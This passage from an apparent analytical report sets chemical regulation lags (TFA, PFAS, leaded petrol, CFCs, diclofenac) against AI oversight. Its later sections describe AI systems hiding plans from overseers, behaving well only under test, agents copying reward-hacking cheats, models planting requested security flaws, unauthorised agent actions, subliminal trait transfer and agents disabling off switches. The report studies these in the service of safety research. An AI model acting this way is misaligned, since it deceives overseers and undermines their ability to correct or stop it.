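Car makers have since moved to the gas HFO-1234yf, which hardly warms the climate and breaks down within weeks into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain carries TFA into rivers and groundwater, where it persists. The European Union counts TFA as a PFAS. Some pesticides and other refrigerants also form it.

In June 2026, the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee unanimously recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction because of its effects on unborn young, according to *RAC-77*, a notice from ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute. The committee also recommended classifying TFA as very persistent and very mobile. The European Commission still has to act on this advice. In Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant*, the chemist Hans Peter Arp estimates that this will take nine to 15 months.

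In July, EFSA lowered the daily intake of TFA that it considers safe from 0.05 to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. EFSA's *PLS*, a plain-language summary of the review, explains that the most sensitive effect in animals was on thyroid hormones. EFSA divided the harmless dose by the usual safety factor of 100 and then by another five, partly because nobody had done a long-term cancer study. Without the extra factor, the limit would have risen to 0.07 milligrams. According to The Straits Times' *EU watchdog reduces safe level of exposure to 'forever chemical' TFA* (2026), new limits for drinking water are likely to come next.

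TFA in water is still far below a harmful level by this standard, but it is rising. PAN Europe's *EU-wide call to ban PFAS pesticides after rise of TFA* (2026) reports official measurements taken about five years apart at 16 groundwater sites in Austria. TFA rose at every site, and the average went from 1.36 to 2.86 micrograms per litre. A 60-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of such water a day takes in less than 1 per cent of EFSA's limit. If the concentration kept doubling about every five years, the water alone would bring that adult to the limit in a little over 30 years. Two rounds of samples from 16 sites are weak evidence for such a forecast, and PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, links the Austrian increase to farming, not refrigerants. But because TFA persists, waiting for stronger evidence risks much more harm than it would with a substance that disappeared within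 a year.

Refrigerants that form no TFA are already on sale. *German agencies classify TFA as toxic substance*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), lists hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide, air and ammonia, one of the substances CFCs replaced a century ago. EIA, the campaign group that found the Chinese foam makers using CFC-11, complains that EU rules still allow companies to switch to PFAS refrigerants when they don't need to.

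### From long chains to short ones

In 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS by the end of 2002. Other companies then started supplying it. Eight producers later agreed with the EPA to phase out PFOA by the end of 2015. Many manufacturers switched to PFAS with shorter carbon chains, or to GenX, which replaces PFOA in making non-stick plastics.

Dosunmu and colleagues report that many of these substitutes accumulate less in the body and are less toxic than PFOS and PFOA, but also persist and travel through the environment. Products often need more of them, because a chain of eight carbon atoms works best at repelling water and grease. The EPA helped companies make the switch even though little or no information about their hazards was available.

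Dosunmu and colleagues blame this partly on haste. Regulators tend to set short phase-out periods for products they ban, so companies have to choose a substitute before anyone has tested it properly. Long-term studies are also expensive for a chemical that companies still make in small amounts. A shorter control lag for one product can therefore lead to a worse replacement.

Yet regulating PFAS one at a time is slow. The EU added a group of PFOA's longer-chain relatives to its list of persistent pollutants two decades after it first restricted PFOS, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026). *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026) describes a general restriction, now before the European Commission, that covers all non-degradable PFAS in all uses, although it may allow exemptions.

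### Whether a substitute restarts the clock

The dates suggest that authorities usually control a harmful substitute sooner than the original product.

| Place | Original product | Deployment to control | Substitute | Deployment to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leaded petrol | 1923–1985 (62 years) | MTBE | 1979–1999, in California (20 years) |
| Whole atmosphere | CFCs | c. 1931–1987 (56 years) | HFCs | c. 1990–2016 (26 years) |
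| US drinking water | PFOA | 1951–2024 (73 years) | GenX | c. 2009–2024 (15 years) |

The GenX date may not last, because the EPA has since planned to withdraw that limit.

The second delay was between a fifth and a half as long as the first, probably because much of the knowledge carried over. Before car makers adopted HFCs, scientists knew that these gases would warm the climate. Toxicologists who studied GenX already knew what PFOA did to animals, and laboratories had the equipment to look for similar chemicals.

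CFCs are the counterexample. They replaced refrigerants known to be dangerous, but knowing about those dangers gave nobody a reason to look at the stratosphere, and the harm from CFCs took 54 years to detect. When a substitute does harm through a new pathway, knowledge of the earlier harm may not shorten the delay at all. The table also leaves out any substitute whose harm nobody has noticed yet.

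A substitute may do as much damage as the original product even if the delay is much shorter, because it can take over a large market. In the invented example, yearly use reached 16 tonnes after 28 years. A substitute that took over the whole market then would start at 16 tonnes a year and, without any further growth, would match the original product's total of 151 tonnes in nine and a half years.

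### Speed, lag and persistence together

If each tonne stays in the environment for an average of *T* years, total exposure is simply total use multiplied by *T*. With *L* for the whole lag from deployment to control,

total exposure = *u* × *T* × (*D* / ln 2) × (2^(*L*/*D*) − 1)

The unit is the tonne-year, one tonne present for one year. The table again starts from sales of one tonne a year.

| Case | Doubling time *D* (years) | Lag *L* (years) | Lifetime *T* (years) | Exposure (tonne-years) |
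|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 | 28 | 52 | 7,900 |
| Less persistent | 7 | 28 | 26 | 3,900 |
| Stopped earlier | 7 | 21 | 52 | 3,700 |
| Slower spread | 14 | 28 | 52 | 3,200 |
| Faster spread | 3.5 | 28 | 52 | 67,000 |
| Gone within about a year | 7 | 28 | 1 | 150 |

Halving the lifetime halves the exposure, but halving the doubling time makes it more than eight times as large. In the starting case, about 130 of the 151 tonnes are still in the environment on the day of the ban, so 86 per cent of the exposure comes afterwards. For the substance that lasts a year, about 10 per cent does.

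This formula measures exposure, which is only a proxy for damage. Diclofenac would score very low because it disappears quickly, yet the vultures may need many decades to recover. When the damage outlasts the substance, the victims' recovery time matters more than *T*.

Persistence is still the easiest of the three quantities to estimate before a product goes on sale, because chemists can measure how fast a substance breaks down without knowing what it might harm. Companies and regulators can also limit how fast a product spreads, which reduces exposure if the harm takes a fixed time to appear, as with the cancers from diethylstilbestrol. But slower growth can increase the total amount used before detection if people notice the harm only when yearly use reaches a certain level. If that level is 16 tonnes and use starts at one tonne a year, a product whose use doubles every seven years reaches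 it after 28 years and a total of 151 tonnes, whereas one whose use doubles every 14 years reaches it after 56 years and 303 tonnes.

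## Why AI oversight faces the same problem, and where the comparison fails

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again, and AI developers do much the same. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that this process gives little protection against the worst outcomes of very capable AI, because people fix only the problems they notice. One of his examples is leaded petrol.

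Wentworth reasons that if developers can see the problems in their systems and keep fixing them, people will probably survive advanced AI. A catastrophe would therefore most likely come from problems that this process misses, so safety research should concentrate on those. This reasoning doesn't establish how likely such problems are, and for that Wentworth relies mainly on examples and analogies.

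He writes that laboratory tests could not have found the harm from leaded petrol, and that a useful test would have had to run for decades on a large scale. The first claim is mostly right, since running an engine on the fuel shows nothing about children's intelligence. The second is too strong, because Needleman's main study compared only 158 children, and in principle someone could have run a similar study about ten years after sales began. CFCs fit the argument better, because testing a refrigerator would not have led anyone to think of the stratosphere.

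Trial and error can also hide faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers remove the messages, and the software then fails silently. He thinks training AI on people's approval of its behaviour similarly fixes some faults and makes the others harder to see. Chemical regulation has a rough parallel in the screens for fat-soluble substances, which miss some PFAS.

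### Questions nobody asks and answers nobody can check

In another of Wentworth's examples, he asks a future AI model to design a fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works, he puts the plans online, and the world gets cheap, clean power. But he never asked whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. If he had, the model would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention the risk.

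More testing of the generator as a power source would not have revealed the danger. Diclofenac was similar, because farmers could see that it helped their cattle, but nobody asked how it would affect vultures.

One remedy would be to have an AI suggest the questions. Wentworth replies with a story about a medieval lord at war with someone who can make gunpowder. The lord sees his enemy run water through a heap of dung and then add coal and sulphur, which looks like a harmless ritual. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places.

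The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. To test the powder, he would have to make explosives in his own yard, following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

Wentworth adds that people outside a field also struggle to tell good human experts from bad ones. The history of lead supports him, since the National Research Council consulted Kehoe and left out Patterson.

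### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen harm

Some overseers hope to catch a dangerous AI system by inspecting its reasoning. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), Wentworth objects that there may be no dangerous thought to find. He compares people to the Hawaii chaff flower, a plant that died out because builders who had no plan to kill it, and probably hardly thought about it, changed its surroundings. If an AI system harmed people in the same way, an overseer would have to work out the consequences of its plans for themselves.

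A commenter who writes as leogao replied that this covers several different situations. The comment is about human extinction, but the same division works for smaller harms:

- **The system intends the harm.** The harm is a step towards its goal, for example because it prevents people from switching the system off.
- **The system foresees the harm without caring.** The harm is a side effect, and the system's own predictions include it.
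- **The system does not foresee the harm.** It may have been negligent, or it may have tried hard and still missed the pathway.

The industrial cases fall mostly under the last heading, although some moved as people learned more.

| Kind of harm | Industrial example | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | None of the nine dated cases | – |
| Foreseen and accepted | Minamata, after Chisso's cat experiment in October 1959 | The company's own records |
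| Unforeseen through lack of care | Diclofenac and vultures | Feeding treated meat to a few birds |
| Unforeseen despite ordinary care | CFCs in the 1930s | A theory that nobody had yet proposed |

Better access to what the producer knew would have helped at Minamata after October 1959, but no investigator could have found a warning about ozone in a refrigerator company's files in 1935. The same limit applies to what AI researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it actually knows. A solution would reveal only the harms that the model had predicted.

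As leogao points out, a solution could even encourage ignorance. If a system expects people to switch it off once they learn of a plan's harmful effects, it has an incentive to choose plans whose harm it can't predict. Companies can have a similar incentive, judging by the missing data on PFAS.

In leogao's view, harms that an AI system could not have foreseen even with great effort are basically unavoidable and mostly outside the problem of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. That may be true of the system, but the overseer still has to deal with the harm, as governments did with CFCs.

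### Whether a dangerous plan would involve its overseers

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks Wentworth underestimates how much a dangerous system would have to think about people. People don't want AI to seize power and will watch for signs of it. If they fail to notice, the most obvious explanation is that the system hid its plan, which would require it to consider what people might see. Shlegeris accepts that an extremely powerful system could ignore human resistance, as a person building a house can ignore ants, but thinks disaster is less likely to happen that way.

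Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argues that while a system runs on computers that people supervise and can switch off, many of its easiest plans, such as asking for more resources, would reveal what it was trying to do. If it consistently avoids such plans, either its reasoning or its training must have taken human reactions into account. Shah finds Wentworth's argument more plausible for a system running on computers that nobody oversees.

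Wentworth answers that people would probably put up so little effective resistance that the system could mostly ignore them. He does not think this would require an enormous gap in ability.

Shlegeris and Shah have the better argument about takeovers, because people would try to stop one if they saw it coming. Their reasoning is much less reassuring about side effects that nobody recognises as harmful. Farmers gave diclofenac to their cattle openly, and no one had any reason to stop them; an AI system that recommended such a drug would likewise have nothing to hide from its overseers.

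### Asking the system and learning from failures

Others in the discussion think a capable system would at least know about serious side effects. Donald Hobson argues that a superhuman AI would track all the consequences that might matter to its goals, and that human extinction would surely be one of them. Kaj Sotala adds that people influence the world so much, and are such a useful resource, that a superintelligence would hardly plan a takeover without considering them. Wentworth replies to Hobson with only the phrase "Lazy data structures", which refers to a programming technique in which a computer works out a value only when the value is needed.

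Hobson's argument is strong for extinction and weaker for smaller harms. A system designing a tyre has good reason to predict how the rubber will crack, but what happens to coho salmon doesn't affect whether the tyre works.

If the system knows that an action will cause harm, overseers can ask it. Shlegeris suggests asking, as often as every five minutes if necessary, whether people will be happy with the results of a proposed action. Wentworth doubts that developers know how to train a model to answer from its own picture of the world instead of giving a plausible reply. He also points out that Shlegeris's question misses effects that people would dislike but never notice. For example, an honest adviser in 1994 could have told Indian farmers that they would be happy with diclofenac, even though it went on to poison vultures that fed on treated cattle.

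A commenter called William_S proposes training the system to criticise plans, rewarding it whenever its criticism convinces people that they would be unhappy with the outcome. He concedes that it might then learn to make good plans look bad, so someone would also have to check the criticisms, perhaps with other AI systems arguing the opposite case. He calls this a "hard but potentially tractable problem". In this report's terms, such a critic would find more unmodelled pathways but also raise more false alarms.

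Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more hopeful about trial and error. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argues that researchers can learn a lot from experiments and failures, including small models built to show how alignment goes wrong. He also thinks that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so experience may not force them to solve it in time.

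The industrial record supports Christiano on checking, but only for claims that something causes a particular harm. Once the team in Pakistan suspected diclofenac, feeding experiments on a few dozen birds confirmed that it was killing vultures. The claim that a drug harms nothing is far harder to check, because someone would have to test every species and every route, including those nobody has thought of. An overseer who approves an AI system's plan as safe is relying on this second kind of claim.

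In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the writer and researcher Max Harms imagines a careful team that starts with a fairly capable, mostly obedient AI and tries to improve it step by step until it reliably accepts correction. He estimates the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about what the team wants. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent.

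Harms says he is thinking aloud with these numbers. He considers the project reckless and disputes only Wentworth's certainty that it would fail. Wentworth replies that people who rely on indirect measurements are usually not measuring what they think they are. Kehoe made this mistake when he assumed that the lead levels in Mexican farmers were natural. But Patterson corrected it with better measurements, so such mistakes need not be permanent.

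### A circuit that became a radio

Computer-driven design was exploiting unforeseen physical pathways more than twenty years ago. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but this circuit had to work without one. A computer connected ten transistors through programmable switches, scored each arrangement, and generated new ones from the best.

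The target was 25,000 cycles a second. The score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target, but also a strong output, even if it was only noise. Without that extra reward, evolution could not get started. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Each scoring test lasted only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. Nobody had designed a receiver, and the score did not measure whether a circuit generated its signal or picked it up.

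Other circuits depended on other equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope used to examine them, because current flowed through it. Others stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have discovered the radio. Programmers must decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect a simulated circuit, and they would have left out the neighbouring computers. A safety test in a simulated world has the same weakness, since it can reveal only harms that occur through pathways its designers included.

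The radio did no harm, and the researchers discovered it by examining the output directly instead of relying on the score. Side effects far from the laboratory would have been much harder to find, because nobody would have known where to measure.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

AI models can also pass on traits through data that appears unrelated to those traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" language model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes began to prefer the same animal.

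Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 number lists for each set of training data. They discarded any list that contained anything other than numbers and separators, then asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each. One model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers before training, and in up to 50.4 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves.

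The effect largely disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of each conversation differed between training and testing. It also occurred only with LoRA, a training method that uses less computing power because it adjusts a small addition to the model, and not when the team retrained the whole model. Nief and colleagues therefore consider it an unreliable way for traits to spread. But LoRA is common, and with other standing instructions the share of wolf answers reached 97.9 per cent.

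Later research has found related effects. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that handle images can pass on visual preferences through numerical labels for an unrelated task, and that more training data can strengthen the effect. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites Draganov and colleagues, who transferred biases between different families of models and found that none of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data.

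A developer who checks training data for unwanted content would find only numbers in these lists. The search of tyre water for known pollutants failed for much the same reason. Subliminal learning is relevant here because inspecting the data can miss the route by which a model picks up a trait, although it is not a physical harm and a preference for wolves is harmless.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

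Developers have long known that AI models sometimes cheat on tests, but they have mostly studied one model at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined what happens when AI agents can see each other's work. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to tailor its code to the tests and to report any task it could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had cheated, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer that the test required.

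| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, seeing only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, seeing a cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| Seeing a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, where other agents could still see how to pass. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting them would stop the spread.

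Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Timing mattered a great deal in smaller teams, where, after a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat but 82 per cent copied one the system had already accepted.

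The results do not apply equally to all models. One OpenAI model accounted for about 80 per cent of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule.

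This cheating isn't a physical harm either, but it resembles Minamata more than CFCs because people knew about the hazard and had paid less attention to the route. Tests of single agents would have missed most of it, because the same model behaved very differently once it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

### How AI systems differ from products

AI systems differ from chemicals in ways that change the length of each lag. A chemical does the same thing wherever it goes, cannot answer questions, and takes years to withdraw. The effects listed here are based mostly on reasoning rather than measured delays.

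| Difference | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Operators can record what an AI system does | Shorter time from first signal to attribution |
| Effects within software often appear quickly | Shorter time from deployment to first signal |
| An operator can halt many copies together | Shorter control lag |
| A system takes many different actions | Longer time from first signal to attribution |
| A system may behave differently during a test | Longer time from deployment to first signal |
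| New versions and habits spread quickly | More damage during a lag of the same length |

**An AI system's logs record its actions, not their effects.** If fish died downstream of a factory run by an AI system, investigators could look up every valve it had opened. The team that studied the salmon deaths had no such record. But somebody would still have to notice the dead fish, and the logs would have to reach people willing to investigate. 3M's monkey studies did not reach such people for decades.

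**Biological harms can take much longer to appear than software failures.** A program that deletes the wrong files may cause complaints within minutes. If an AI system designed a drug like diethylstilbestrol, the cancers would still take more than a decade to appear. By then, the company might have retired the system, and halting it would not prevent the cancers.

**Variety makes patterns harder to see.** Diclofenac damaged every vulture's kidneys in the same way, so researchers could compare the carcasses. Suppose an AI system takes 100 million actions a day, and one in ten million causes serious harm by an unforeseen route. A test of 10,000 actions before release would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including at least one such case. After release, there would be about ten a day. Someone would probably notice quickly if all ten happened in the same way, but if each happened differently, they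 would look like unrelated accidents.

An AI system that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, whereas 6PPD reacts with ozone whether or not anyone is testing it. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a chemical. This matters mainly for harms that the system intends or foresees, because it has no reason to hide a side effect it has not noticed.

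**Fast spread has mixed effects.** Indian farmers took several years to adopt diclofenac, whereas a company can give all its customers a new version of an AI system almost at once. More use produces more cases, which can reveal a harm sooner. But if everyone receives the new version together, there is no unexposed group to compare them with, as happened with lead. And if the harm takes a fixed time to appear, faster spread adds victims without revealing the harm any sooner.

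**Halting a system does not undo what it has done.** An operator can switch off the copies on its own computers, but not those that other people have downloaded. The plans for Wentworth's generator would stay online after the model that designed it had stopped. A new chemical designed by an AI would stay on the market until regulators banned it, with the usual control lag. The recovery lag would then depend on the chemical and its victims, not on the AI.

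The means of correction can also fail. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars that engineers could repair by sending it new software. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

Even a reliable off switch would remove only part of the control lag. Chisso could have stopped discharging mercury in 1959, and the government could have ordered it to. Instead, the company disputed the evidence, officials protected the industry, and the discharges continued until May 1968. A company or government that depends on an AI system could delay switching it off in the same way.

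## Methods for limiting AI side effects that nobody specified

An overseer can't forbid a side effect that nobody has thought of, so AI researchers have looked for methods that don't require a list of harms. They have tried penalising systems for changing the world, asking systems what they expect to happen, and rewarding only steps that a person can judge beforehand. All three methods work better against harms that the system foresees than against harms it doesn't.

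### Putting a price on change

Designers often train an AI agent with a reward function, a rule that gives it points for what it achieves. The agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most points and ignores everything the reward function leaves out. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. If only speed earns points, the agent breaks the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need a separate penalty for each other object in the room.

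An impact penalty charges the agent for changing the world in general:

total reward = reward for the task − weight × size of the change

A penalty for side effects discourages damage without forbidding it, because some tasks require damage. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them. If hitting a vase would save the agent only a little time, the penalty outweighs the benefit, so the agent goes around it.

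The designer has to decide what to compare the changed world with. Comparing it with the starting state gives the agent a reason to prevent all change. In a simulated sushi restaurant, such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. Comparing it with a world in which the agent never acted causes a different problem. An agent that earned points for rescuing a vase from a belt collected them and then put the vase back to be smashed, because that is what would have happened without the agent. Researchers avoided both problems by comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that moment.

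Researchers also had to measure the size of the change. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the former state, so breaking one vase drew the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna's team proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder an action makes it, on average, to reach each possible state of the world. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that rewards agents for remaining able to complete possible later tasks.

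Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a more general measure, *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which it does not have to pursue, and the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of them. Spilling paint in a factory gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designer really had in mind but failed to write down. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used, the reward for taking action *a* is

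*R*(*a*) − *λ* × (1/*n*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

*R* is the reward for the task, *λ* is the weight and *n* is the number of auxiliary goals. *Q*ᵢ is the best total score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i*, either after acting or after doing nothing.

### The fish that are not in the model

Suppose an AI system runs one of the factories in the invented case and is deciding whether to put the additive in the cooling water. It has three auxiliary goals, on which it could score 10, 8 and 6 if it did nothing. Using the additive would kill the bullheads downstream, and this would lower the system's possible score on the second goal to 5.

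| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Average change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the additive; the system's model includes the harm to fish | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 | *λ* |
| Use the additive; the model leaves it out | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If clean pipes are worth 0.8 points and *λ* is 1, a system that predicts the harm scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for using the additive, so it leaves it out. A system that doesn't predict the harm scores 0.8 and uses the additive, which kills the fish whether or not the system predicted it. Raising *λ* doesn't help, because the average change this system predicts is still zero.

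The designer doesn't need to know that fish matter, since even randomly chosen auxiliary goals can depend on them. But the system has to predict what will happen to the fish. *Be Considerate*, a 2021 paper on side effects, also points out that attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in what the agent itself can achieve, rather than what others can. If none of the auxiliary goals depends on fish, the system can correctly predict that they will die and still incur no penalty.

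Delayed harm can also escape the penalty. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can disable its own off switch. With the settings in their tests, staying on forever was worth 250 points on an auxiliary goal. An agent that did nothing could still disable the switch one step later, which was worth 249, so comparing single steps gave a penalty of 1 instead of 250. To fix this, the team simulated several more steps of inaction (nine in their experiments). Krakovna's team included all later steps but gave distant ones less weight. Both methods need a model that predicts the delayed effect, and nobody had one for diethylstilbestrol in 1947.

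The formula counts gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

### Tests in simulated worlds

The 2019 tests used five small grid puzzles. In one, the agent could reach its goal sooner by pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. The full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five, but a version that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, failed the off-switch puzzle. An early form of relative reachability failed two. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

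The harder 2020 tests used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules, and a single auxiliary goal that a program had generated from what the agent saw. The agent earned points for tasks such as building grey patterns, while the researchers kept a score, hidden from the agent, of how much it disturbed green ones. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, Turner and colleagues found that an agent with the penalty caused 39 per cent as many side effects as one without it and earned 11 per cent more reward. In the other three tasks, side effects fell to between 28 and about 75 per cent. When the penalty's weight was too large, the agent stopped moving.

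A cruder penalty, which counted changed cells, prevented more damage in two of the tasks with less activity. But where new cells kept appearing, the agent trained with it wandered and usually earned no reward.

These results show that an agent can avoid damage that its reward function does not penalize. However, the agent could observe the green cells, so the tests provide little evidence about harm it cannot observe.

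### Side effects of language-model agents

Most AI agents that companies now use are language models that operate software. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how often these agents do more than the user asked in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted any other change as collateral damage.

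Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests caused many of these changes. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate for successful runs was 4.1 per cent. When asked to forward a colleague's email, for example, models often picked one of two matching emails without asking which the user meant. On ambiguous tasks, models acted too soon 38.8 per cent of the time, although their instructions told them to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do*, another 2026 paper, describes a similar problem in training, where none of its model variants learned to ask which contact the user meant.

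The models in the benchmark, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest. The rate also varied from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, so the average is a poor estimate of any one system's rate.

Checking actions against a list of permissions can catch an unauthorised change that nobody thought to include in a list of harms. But it misses any harm caused by an authorised action. For example, Indian farmers were allowed to give their cattle diclofenac, which poisoned vultures that fed on the carcasses.

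Some safeguards check whether the agent could undo an action. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote out by hand how each software tool changes a database. Before a call that would change something, their program looks for a sequence of other calls that would reverse it, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. They tested the program in simulated customer service, measuring task completion but not prevented harm. Average task scores rose in eight of 18 combinations of model and industry. Stronger models often did worse with the safeguard, and the best one's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks.

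*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. Its system puts any unrecognised call in the strictest class, which is a sensible default for unknown tools. It does not protect against unforeseen effects of tools already on the list. The ratings are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 matched the original list.

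In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file appeared to undo the agent's change successfully, but it also erased what a colleague had written afterwards. Physical effects are even harder to reverse. A factory's agent can cancel its next order of the additive, but that will not save the eggs that have already failed.

### Penalties based on overseers' scores

Attainable utility preservation needs an estimate of the best achievable score on every auxiliary goal, which is impractical for most language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace these estimates with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller and weaker models. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences, multiplied by a weight that changes with experience:

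new weight = old weight + step size × (recorded harm − target rate)

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fixes for 300 software problems. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in its most thorough fix. Ten overseers, all copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the fixes without knowing which flaws to expect. When the system always chose the most thorough fix, 55 per cent of the chosen fixes contained a planted flaw and 29 per cent solved their problem. With a target of 5 per cent, 5.0 per cent contained a flaw, but only 14.3 per cent solved their problem. Always choosing the least thorough fix, which never had a planted flaw, would have solved 12 per cent of the problems.

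The loss of reward was smaller in a text adventure game with moral choices. A target of 10 per cent reduced the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, and the average reward from 54 to 49.

The overseers in these tests could recognise the harm when they saw it. Overman and Bayati show that if overseers score a harmful action almost the same as the safe default, the system must give their scores a very large weight to reject it. Suppose the harmful action is worth one extra point to the agent. If the overseers' scores for the two actions differ by 0.5 in total, a weight of 2 stops it. If they differ by 0.01, the weight must be 100, and if they don't differ at all, no weight is enough.

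The adjustment can make matters worse when nobody notices the harm. With the step size of 0.3 from the software test and a target of 5 per cent, each recorded violation raises the weight by 0.285, and each action without one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen apparently harmless actions therefore cancel the increase from one recorded violation. If the factory's additive were killing fish and nobody had recorded it, the system would become less cautious with every dose until the weight reached zero.

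Overman and Bayati also prove a limit on the long-run rate of harm that holds even when harm is reported late. But if reports can take up to *D* steps, the limit after *t* steps includes the term (*D* + 1)/(*t* + 1). Until the system has taken more than *D* steps, that term alone is at least 1, so the limit allows harm at every step. If the harm were a cancer that appeared 15 years later, the proof would guarantee nothing for at least the first 15 years. They also warn that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

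### Asking the system what it knows

If a system already predicts a harm, the simplest remedy is to have it report that harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to do this. Its principle of *informed oversight* requires the overseer to know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and to judge correctly whether to endorse that output. If a plan has harmful side effects, the overseer can ask about them. The system then either answers honestly or decides to hide them, and a good enough inspection of its internal workings would reveal that decision.

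Their definition of knowledge includes information that the system can't put into words but that researchers could extract from its internal activity.

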